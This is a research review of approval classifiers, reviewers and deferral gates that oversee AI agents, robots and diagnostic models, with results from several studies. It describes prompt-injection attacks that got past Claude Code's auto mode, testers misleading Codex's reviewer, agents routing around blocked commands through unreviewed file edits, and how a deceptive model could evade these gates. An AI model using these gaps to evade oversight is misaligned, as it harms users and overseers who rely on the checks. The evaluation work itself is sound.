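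Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is the cleanest of the three results because the test attacks were hidden from Anthropic, but it measures improvement on deliberate attacks, not the miss rate in ordinary work.

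All three come from the company that sells the product, although outside firms carried out two of them. Anthropic published no false-positive rate with the 89% or the 7%, which matters because any gate can catch more of the actions it should stop by blocking more actions overall.

### Independent tests

Two university groups tested auto mode on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target is not. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 run, a miss rate of 81.0%.

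Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, and the classifier never examined such edits. For example, when the usual command for deleting a stored file was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the stored items. This workaround may be rarer in practice than in the test, since most project folders do not contain live operational records. But some hold configuration files that control running systems, where the assumption that the user can simply undo an edit may fail.

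The classifier also did badly on the actions it examined. It allowed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Anthropic's March article gives "cancel my job" as an example of a request that should not let the agent pick the closest match by name, yet auto mode missed 17 of 32 unsafe actions in the job-cancellation tasks. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with the 17% from real use, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode seems much better at recognising obviously dangerous commands than at working out which of several similar things the user meant. The share of requests completed safely rose only from 29.7% without the gate to 32.8% with it.

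*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied harm that doesn't appear in the command itself. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project file called a Makefile determines what it deletes, which could include the source code and its whole history. A gate that reads only the command can't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one.

An alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It works in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access, where it saves a snapshot, runs the command, and writes a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which connections it attempted. A language model then judges whether those effects fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

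Wu and colleagues tested this on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding requests that can go wrong, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. They paired each of their own tasks with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

| Approval in Claude Code | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden effects | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
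| Auto mode's classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

With no approval, harm occurred in 19.7% of the SABER tasks and 71.6% of the hidden-effect tasks, so auto mode prevented only a small part of the harm. The test used another company's model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it is better evidence about the design than about how the product performs with Anthropic's models.

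Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter gate, an approver that saw the full conversation but no report of effects. It prevented much more harm than auto mode but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm further but didn't change the share of harmless twins blocked. In the researchers' own test system, a report of observed effects cut that share to 1.0%. Caper took about 3 seconds to decide on a typical command, no longer than the same approver without the report, and the isolated run added half a second.

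Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a change on a remote server, so Caper turns off the network. A malicious program could behave well until it detects that it is no longer in a test run, and neither benchmark included such an attack. Wu and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark on which it did best.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more heavily on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. The agent can do whatever the sandbox permits without review, but it must request approval for anything else. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for separating the acting and reviewing roles because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an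 approval step as an obstacle.

For example, the sandbox permitted 9,280 of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Auto-review examined them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents what the reviewer reads and what happens after a denial. Its choices differ from those in auto mode.

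| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, and edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Results of tool calls | Removed | Included |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | The user approves by hand | The current turn stops |

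Neither reviewer reads the agent's private reasoning, but OpenAI's reads the agent's messages and the tool results, so it can check where a job name came from. It can also look up further facts. However, it is more exposed to planted instructions and to the agent's arguments for its own actions. Anthropic found that the extra text made its classifier worse, but it tested only one model on a small set of cases, so the finding doesn't show which choice is better for a different reviewer. If the user overrules a denial, Codex allows one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

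The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. That suggests few false alarms, but people who approve nearly everything are a weak standard. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour and 99.3% of prompt injections of three kinds. Including other kinds, such as destructive deletions, lowers the prompt injection figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that were not serious enough to deny.

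OpenAI's 90.3% isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 83% on overeager actions, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used 52 real ones. The two gates also protect different boundaries. An agent can delete the source code in the project folder without leaving the Codex sandbox, so that action would never reach Auto-review. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because the same is true of most of the harms in their benchmarks.

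Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also say that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Prompt injection with and without the gate

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products against prompt injection, running 72 attack scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

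The zero result is mostly due to the models themselves. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The gate had almost nothing left to stop, so the test can hardly measure its contribution, just as a guard model adds little by flagging prompts that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

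The results for Codex are more informative about what a gate adds. With full access and no review, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, the number fell to 42, though the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may not apply to the current version.

Repeating each scenario ten times measures how reliably a model resists those 72 attacks but gives little evidence about others. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. On August 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic published it, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack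 succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Those samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that the test's zero result does not extend beyond its own scenarios. Crosley adds that every step of the attack was reasonable by itself, which makes it hard to catch for a gate that approves one action at a time.

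## How does a gate decide when to hand control to an expert?

An approval classifier checks whether an action is permitted. A frozen policy that steers a robot or plays a game can fail at its task even when every action is permitted, because it isn't skilled enough for the situation. The gate then has to decide when a more capable expert should take over. The deferral rule described earlier, which weighs the expert's advantage against the penalty for asking, treats each case separately, but in a robot task each choice affects what comes next. If the robot drops a cup at step 40, an expert who takes over at step 41 has a harder job than one who took over at step 39.

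### The yield-or-request-control problem

Danesh and colleagues call this problem Learning to Yield and Request Control (YRC). A novice and an expert take turns controlling the same body, such as a robot or a video-game character. The gate gets no information from inside the expert, which could be a person or a commercial system that outsiders can only send requests to.

The developer has to build the gate without the expert, using only the frozen novice and a set of training tasks that the novice has already mastered. The expert and unfamiliar tasks appear only when the gate is in use. The journal version of the work, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this setting YRC-0.

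A gate's score is the task reward minus the cost of asking. For each step on which the expert acts, the reward is

r = R − αR̄.

Here R is the task reward for that step, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a number between 0 and 1, chosen by the user, that sets the size of the penalty for using the expert. Nothing is subtracted when the novice acts. At α = 1, a gate that always uses the expert gets about zero reward on average.

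In an invented example, an expert working alone earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. If the user sets α at 0.5, each expert step deducts 0.1 points. Using the expert throughout then scores 10 − 5 = 5 points, while the novice alone scores 4. A gate that calls the expert for ten well-chosen steps and earns 9 points scores 9 − 1 = 8. Because users will differ on how much to deduct for expert help, Danesh and colleagues run each gate at several values of α and combine the results into one number, the area under the curve of reward against α.

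### Choosing a gate by simulation

A developer can easily produce candidate gates, for example by trying different thresholds on the novice's confidence. Choosing among them is harder when neither the expert nor the new tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues solve this by testing the gates with stand-ins for both.

| Role | In use | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The frozen novice | A deliberately weakened novice |
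| Expert | The real expert | The frozen novice |
| Tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | The novice's training tasks |

To make the weakened novice, the developer runs the original training algorithm on only a few of the training tasks, so it does badly on the rest. The real novice has mastered all of them, so it can play the expert in the simulation. For a confidence gate, the developer runs the weakened novice 64 times, ranks its confidence scores, and picks eleven evenly spaced scores as candidate thresholds. The developer then takes the threshold with the highest reward in the simulation and uses it with the real novice and the real expert. This seems to assume that a given confidence score means about the same thing for both novices.

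The rehearsal is realistic only if the weakened novice is about as bad at the old tasks as the real novice is at the new ones. The developer therefore has to know the real novice's average score on the new tasks in advance. Danesh and colleagues aimed for equal scores, but limited computing power made them accept a weakened novice that scored up to five times as high on the old tasks as the real novice did on the new ones, provided it scored no more than half as high as the real novice on the old tasks. They dropped the environments where they couldn't meet these conditions, and they say the method worked poorly in many of those. The published comparison is therefore limited to environments that suit the method.

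### Simple gates and random ones

The figures here come from the February 2025 preprint, which covers 19 environments (3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot-arm tasks). The new tasks differed from the training tasks in, for example, maze size, level difficulty or block colour. Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 gates, using 23 methods. Many of the methods are variants of one another, such as five ways of measuring the novice's confidence. Others use a detector that flags states unlike those in training. The comparison also includes always using the expert, never using it, and tossing a coin at every step to decide.

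No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Methods that used the simulation came first in 14, and fixed rules such as the coin toss came first in the other five. One of the strongest methods called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in the simulation. It beat more sophisticated gates in several environments, even though the tuning controlled only how often it called the expert. Getting about the right amount of help may therefore account for much of what the other gates achieved.

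Danesh and colleagues then looked for the weak point by replacing one part of the procedure at a time. When they chose among the same candidates with a perfect test, using the real expert and the real new tasks, the results barely improved in most environments, so the simulation was already a good enough way to choose. When they replaced the candidates with neural networks trained by trial and error on the new tasks, with the expert present, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A gate that applies a single threshold to a single score is apparently too simple for many of these tasks, however carefully the developer sets the threshold.

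The trained networks also provide some evidence about what input a gate should use. In 15 environments, networks given the raw observation, such as the game screen, did better than those given only the novice's internal state. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained only to work alone doesn't develop signs of uncertainty that a gate can easily extract. But these networks were trained using the expert and the new tasks, which a developer in the YRC setting can't train with, so the finding may not apply to gates built without them.

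### A probe that calls a stronger robot policy

A gate that reads only activations can still be useful if its developer has records of the novice failing. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) describes such a gate for SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The expert is π0.5, a policy of the same type with 4.14 billion parameters, and both policies stay frozen.

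SmolVLA plans ten movements at a time. The gate takes 720 activations from one layer, averages them over the ten movements, and passes the averages to a probe that outputs a risk score. Chen trained the probe on only the first 30% of each recorded episode, so that it had to predict early whether the episode would end in failure. Its AUROC on that part was 0.764. An earlier version scored only 0.50 because a programming error made it read a stored value that never changed during the episode.

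The probe in the released *AEGIS* files is a ten-kilobyte logistic regression. The paper's method section describes a network with 256 hidden units, which would need hundreds of kilobytes, so the logistic regression probably produced the results.

Chen set the threshold so that about 10% of early steps in successful episodes would trigger a switch. Neighbouring steps in an episode resemble each other, so this doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms per episode. The gate also can't switch during the first fifth of an episode. When a switch is triggered, the strong policy takes over at the end of the current ten-movement plan. It keeps control for at least 30 steps and gives it back only after the risk score has stayed below a second, lower threshold. Without that delay, control would pass back and forth when the score hovered around the threshold.

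The gate may also trigger at most 26 times in an episode of 520 steps. This limit does little to restrict the strong policy's total time in control, because 26 turns of 30 steps would more than fill the episode. In the main test, the strong policy was in control for 38% of steps.

That test used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, with 70 starting conditions each. SmolVLA alone failed in 646 of the 700 episodes. Chen repeated those episodes with the gate and with two controls. The first control, blind switching, used the strong policy for as many steps as the gate and at similar stages of the episode, but without using the probe. The second, random switching, triggered as often as the gate but at random steps.

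| Arrangement | Failures rescued (of 646) | Successes spoiled (of 54) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy alone | 0 | 0 | 7.7% |
| Gate | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 15.6% |
| Blind switching | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random switching | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 11.0% |
| Strong policy throughout | 206 (31.9%) | 8 | 36.0% |

The gate turned about twice as many failures into successes as either control, so the probe picked better moments to switch. But it also turned as many successes into failures as random switching did. This hardly matters for a policy that almost always fails, but if these rates held, the gate would lower overall success for any policy that failed less than about 65% of the time.

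The size of the gate's advantage is uncertain too. The simulator gives slightly different results on different computers, and 212 of the 700 episodes had more than one recorded run. Chen drew one of the available runs for each of these episodes and repeated this 2,000 times. The gate's typical lead over blind switching was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 in the main analysis, and it stayed above zero in every draw. On the hardest third of the tasks, the data don't rule out a lead of zero.

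Chen's controls leave out an even simpler method, which is to let the strong policy run 38% of the episodes, chosen at random, from start to finish. Going by the table, this would rescue about 12% of failures (0.38 × 31.9%) and raise overall success to about 18%, both better than the gate's results. These estimates are rough because episodes differ in length, so 38% of episodes may not be 38% of steps. But they suggest that the strong policy is less effective when it takes over partway through an episode, perhaps because it starts from a situation it would never have got itself into.

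The choice of fallback made more difference than the probe. Chen tried a procedure modelled on HELM, an earlier recovery method. It returns the weak policy to an earlier point and lets it try again. This rescued 15.5% of failures without any stronger policy, which weakens the paper's criticism of earlier work for "asking the same failing policy to try again". The comparison may overstate the benefit of retrying, since a simulator can restore an earlier state exactly but a real robot can't undo a spill. Replacing π0.5 as the fallback with another company's policy, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, also raised the rescue rate to 15.5%, with the same weak policy, probe and threshold.

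Chen estimates from parameter counts that the gated system uses 44% of the computation needed to run the strong policy throughout. The figure rises to about 49% when it includes running the weak policy while the strong one is in control, which is necessary because the probe reads the weak policy's activations. All of these results come from simulation, and both policies did much worse than in the pilot study that led Chen to choose these tasks. The weak policy succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with about 33% in the pilot, and the strong policy succeeded 36% of the time, compared with about 95%.

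A capable general model could also decide for itself when to hand over control, without a separate gate. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks, first controlling the robot directly and then with the option of calling the robot policy π0.5. The combination beat both models alone on ten tasks but did worse than the better one on thirteen. It failed in 59 episodes that GPT-6 Astra had solved by direct control. With a different robot policy, the combination did better on eight tasks and worse on eleven. General ability evidently isn't enough to make a model good at deciding when to delegate.

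### CoDoC and the diagnostic model it couldn't change

In medicine the problem is simpler in one respect, because handing one patient's scan to a clinician doesn't change the next patient's scan. CoDoC, the deferral classifier that Dvijotham and Cemgil presented in 2023, could therefore decide each case separately. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, explains how CoDoC finds the range of scores for which it defers.

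Earlier systems searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the best results on past cases. But screening data contain few patients with the disease, so many pairs fit the past cases equally well, and some do badly on new patients. CoDoC instead estimates, for each possible score, whether deferring to an expert would gain more than it loses.

In an invented set of 100 patients with cancer and 1,000 without, 10 of those with cancer and 50 of those without score around 0.6, where the model predicts cancer. Clinicians clear 30 of the 50 healthy patients but miss 2 of the 10 cancers. Deferring to them at this score lowers sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2 percentage points and raises specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) by 3. If the hospital weighs the two equally, CoDoC should defer. If sensitivity matters twice as much, the weighted loss is 4 points and the gain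 is 3, so the model should decide. CoDoC smooths these counts by letting each past case contribute to the estimates at nearby scores, so that one unusual patient can't move the boundary much.

The main test used historic mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had cancer. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a further opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
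|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the setting that favours sensitivity, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers than the readers did and recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues class this specificity as no worse than that of standard care, but their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, which would mean recalling well over 1,000 more healthy women in this group. The other setting appears to improve both sensitivity and specificity, although only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. The headline claim was 25% fewer false positives, but the rounded figures in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth.

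CoDoC also saved about 1.4 human readings per woman when it deferred to the full double-reading process. This saving depends on the diagnostic model deciding most cases without a person.

A few hundred cases may be enough to train CoDoC, but the English version needed far more. Its developers fitted it to 12,169 cases, 243 of them cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose its settings. A hospital with only a few hundred mammograms would have very few cancers among them.

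On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial tuberculosis detectors. The researchers found that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly with the other two. Those detectors' scores apparently contained too little information about which patients a clinician would diagnose better.

All these results rely on readings that clinicians made before CoDoC existed. A radiologist who receives only the deferred cases, and knows that they were difficult for an AI system, may read them more carefully or less independently than those clinicians did.

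### Clinical trials and deployments

Large prospective studies have since tested simpler gates, which sort patients by the diagnostic system's own risk score. A trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, went furthest in letting the AI system decide alone. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the trial included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI strategy classed mammograms that the system rated low-risk as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* identifies the system as Transpara, version 1.7.

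Every mammogram also went through standard double reading, so a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the AI strategy had dismissed. Researchers could therefore test autonomous decisions without exposing the women to their full risk, much like in the shadow deployments of chatbot gates. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI strategy, and Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the cancer detection rate rose. The extra detections must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, since no radiologist read the others under that strategy, so they are evidence for that support more than for the gate.

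ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned over 100,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 81% of the AI group's cancers at screening, compared with 74% in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows*. The remaining cancers in each group came to light between screenings.

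This is stronger evidence than a historical comparison, because the women were assigned at random and the outcome includes cancers that screening missed. But it doesn't isolate the gate's effect, which would require giving both groups the same AI support and varying only how many radiologists read each mammogram.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after assessment by an AI system in routine use. The system was highly sensitive to skin cancer, but its diagnosis matched the final laboratory result in only 28.6% of cases. This is partly because the system is deliberately cautious. If it gives a mole a 5% chance of being melanoma, it may label the mole "melanoma" so that a dermatologist examines it. The referral may be justified even though the label is usually wrong. Each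 hospital trust can adjust how cautious the system is. This caution leads to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment. If the system cleared some patients who then never reached the clinics, these figures would omit any cancers it missed among them.

The share of cases a gate can settle without a clinician depends heavily on who the patients are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reviewed systems that clear chest X-rays by themselves. The share they handled ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across publications and averaged 42.3%. In a study of over half a million X-rays from ordinary practice, it was 54.8%, which the review describes as a realistic expectation. The systems' average sensitivity was 97.8%, so they missed about one abnormal X-ray in 45. The review puts radiologists' sensitivity at 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease.

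Two other studies used gates closer to CoDoC, based on whether the model is unreliable on a case instead of whether the patient is at low risk. In one, by Sarah Verboom and colleagues, the AI system decided the mammograms it was certain about, whether normal or suspicious, and radiologists read the rest. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports an AUROC of 0.96 on the certain cases and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, so the system was more reliable when it was certain. The hybrid found cancers at the same rate as double reading, 6.6 per 1,000 women, and recalled 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9. (The article prints these as percentages, which would be implausibly high for screening.) At the time, the researchers were still planning a prospective study.

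*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied the same idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. A decision model that chose between them cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. Its accuracy was somewhat lower on two outside test sets than on the developers' own, even though the system adapts to new data when in use.

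## Does an accurate gate make the whole system better?

A gate can predict failure accurately and still lower a system's success rate, because intervening can spoil a run that was going well. For example, Chen's robot gate rescued 65 failing episodes but spoiled 10 of the 54 that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) use these two effects to derive a rule for deciding whether to use a gate.

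### Recovery against disruption

Suppose a developer runs an agent on the same tasks with and without a gate. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails by itself. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that turn into successes with the gate. The disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that turn into failures. The gate adds p·r to the success rate and takes away (1 − p)·d, so

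change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The change is positive only when p is greater than d/(r + d). If r and d are equal, the gate helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

Both rates depend on the intervention as well as the gate's accuracy. In an invented example, a gate catches 90% of failing runs and interrupts 10% of good ones. The intervention rescues 15% of the failing runs it is applied to and spoils half of the good ones it is applied to. The system therefore rescues 13.5% of all failing runs (r = 0.90 × 0.15) and spoils 5% of all good ones (d = 0.10 × 0.50), so the break-even failure rate is 27%. If the agent fails 20% of the time, its success rate would drop by 1.3 percentage points, even though the gate classifies 90% of runs correctly.

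### One critic, three agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold, normally 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. They tested each type of intervention with both raw and calibrated scores, which made four variants.

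The agents ran on three language models. The benchmarks were HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts), GAIA (assistant tasks that use the web and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The table gives each agent's success rate alone and with the best of the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
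| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Picking the best variant biases the results in the critic's favor, but even so, the critic raised success only on ALFWorld, where the agents usually fail. On HotPotQA, the same critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 points and did not lower GLM-4.7's.

In all the spoiled HotPotQA runs, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked for the Cantonese slang term for Westerners that means "ghost man", Qwen-3-8B immediately answered "Gweilo". After three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English word, which counted as wrong. MiniMax-M2.1 often kept retrying until it ran out of steps, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

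Vasudev and colleagues argue that the main problem is how agents respond to correction, and that better prediction would help little. They calculated that intervening only in HotPotQA runs that would otherwise fail would raise success by just 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the agent. In the formula, perfect prediction removes d, so the gain is p·r. Qwen-3-8B fails 43% of these questions (p), so a gain of 7.7 points means the intervention rescues only about 18% of its failures (r).

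This ceiling is good evidence that prediction alone can't add many successes. Better prediction might still have prevented much of the damage, because the critic raised many false alarms. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen-3-8B alone had answered 58 correctly. It therefore intervened repeatedly on at least 36 questions that the agent could answer. A critic with a high AUROC can still raise this many false alarms, and the held-out steps came from only 21 tasks. Still, none of the six thresholds that Vasudev and colleagues tried brought Qwen-3-8B back to its unaided success rate.

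### A pilot of 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the gate before deploying it. The developer would then estimate p, r and d from the results and deploy the gate only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

In the paper's pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed 89.3% of 50 ALFWorld tasks. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%. The actual failure rate was higher, so the formula gives a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points.

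The formula must give the 4.7-point change observed in the pilot because it only rearranges the pilot's own counts, so the match does not confirm a prediction. The full run, in which the agent failed 94% of tasks, is a better test. With the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points there. The actual gain was much smaller.

One reason may be that the pilot contained so few successes. The disruption rate apparently comes from about 16 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 80%. That range alone puts the break-even rate between 71% and 87%. A pilot this small can reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but can't reliably detect a change of two or three points.

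A developer who only wants to know whether the gate helps can compare the two success rates in the pilot. The separate rates are useful for finding what to fix and estimating the effect on an agent that fails more or less often. That estimate assumes that r and d stay the same, and Vasudev and colleagues warn that they probably won't carry over between kinds of task. They also suggest blocking interventions in the first two steps. This would have avoided much of the damage on HotPotQA, but on ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the gain.

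### Waiting until the attempt is finished

Another option is to let the agent finish, run it again, and keep the better attempt. This can't disrupt a good run, because both attempts stay intact. With a perfect judge, choosing the better of two attempts would raise success on HotPotQA by 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than perfectly timed intervention. But this approach requires two full runs, and a good judge may be hard to find. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between attempts with different outcomes, it picked the right one 7 times out of 11 for GLM-4.7 and 2 times out of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

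Finished attempts are also easier to judge than unfinished ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had research agents state their confidence at every step of a web search. This confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end, but no signal they tried exceeded 0.60 halfway through. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about the first line did little to predict whether the final answer would be right. Restarting after a finished attempt with low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting midway, for about the same number of steps. Halfway through, coding agents were easier to judge than research agents, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, possibly because their commands leave lasting changes and they switch direction less often.

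### Better fallbacks, and gates trained on their results

A better fallback can make interruption worthwhile even for an agent that usually succeeds. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* on a coding agent that solved 66.6% of its tasks alone. To catch more failing runs, they set a small monitor so that it also stopped about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. When the agent restarted from scratch, success was 66.8%. When the restarted agent could inspect the stopped run's code edits and use or discard them, success rose to 71.8%. The alarms were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the fallback.

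The gate can also learn where the fallback helps. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. These cases were mixed along the risk scale, so no risk threshold could separate them, even after calibration. Training the same gate to predict the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, cut the average loss from wrong choices by about 80%.

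This applies the earlier deferral rule in the middle of a task. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the fallback, the system with a gate trained on such outcomes handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. With a gate based on the risk of failure, it handed over more tasks (48%) but succeeded on fewer (37%). The gains were small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the fallback was the same model checking its own answer.

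Accurately predicting which runs the fallback will rescue may help little if the fallback rarely does damage. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) predicted with an AUROC of 0.945 which failures an agent would repair if given error messages and a chance to retry. Offering this help selectively gave a success rate of 42.1%, compared with 41.6% for offering it on every task. The selective version also used 68% more tokens, because the agent first had to make an attempt without help.

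As with routers, choosing a model once for each group of tasks worked better than always using the same one or choosing for each request. Jin and colleagues tested a small model and a stronger one on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark, then used the stronger model for the whole benchmark only if it had scored higher. The average score was 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and the cost was 36% lower.

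### Gates that prevent rare, severe harm

The recovery-disruption formula counts every failed task equally. That suits a critic meant to raise the success rate, but an approval classifier may be worth having even if it lowers that rate. Success and harm need separate counts because an agent can finish its task and do damage along the way. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a study of web agents and deceptive websites, counts them separately by sorting runs into four outcomes, based on whether the agent finished the task and whether it caused harm.

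Let h be the share of runs that cause serious harm without the gate, v the share of those harms that the gate prevents, and u the share of otherwise harmless runs in which the gate's intervention causes harm. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do that. If one harmful run is as bad as H lost successes, the gate's net value per run is

p·r − (1 − p)·d + H × [h·v − (1 − h)·u].

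In an invented example, an agent without a gate fails 2,000 of 10,000 runs. The gate rescues 5% of the failures (r) and spoils 5% of the successes (d). That is 100 runs rescued and 400 spoiled, a net loss of 300 successes. Without the gate, 10 runs would cause serious harm. The gate prevents 8 of these and causes no others. It is worth using if one harmful run is worse than 300/8, or about 38, lost successes. Publishing a customer database probably meets that threshold, but saving a file under the wrong name does not.

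A 50-task pilot is too small to settle this. If one run in 1,000 causes serious harm, the chance of seeing at least one such run in 50 is about 5%. Developers therefore have to measure v on test cases designed to be dangerous, and r and d on ordinary work.

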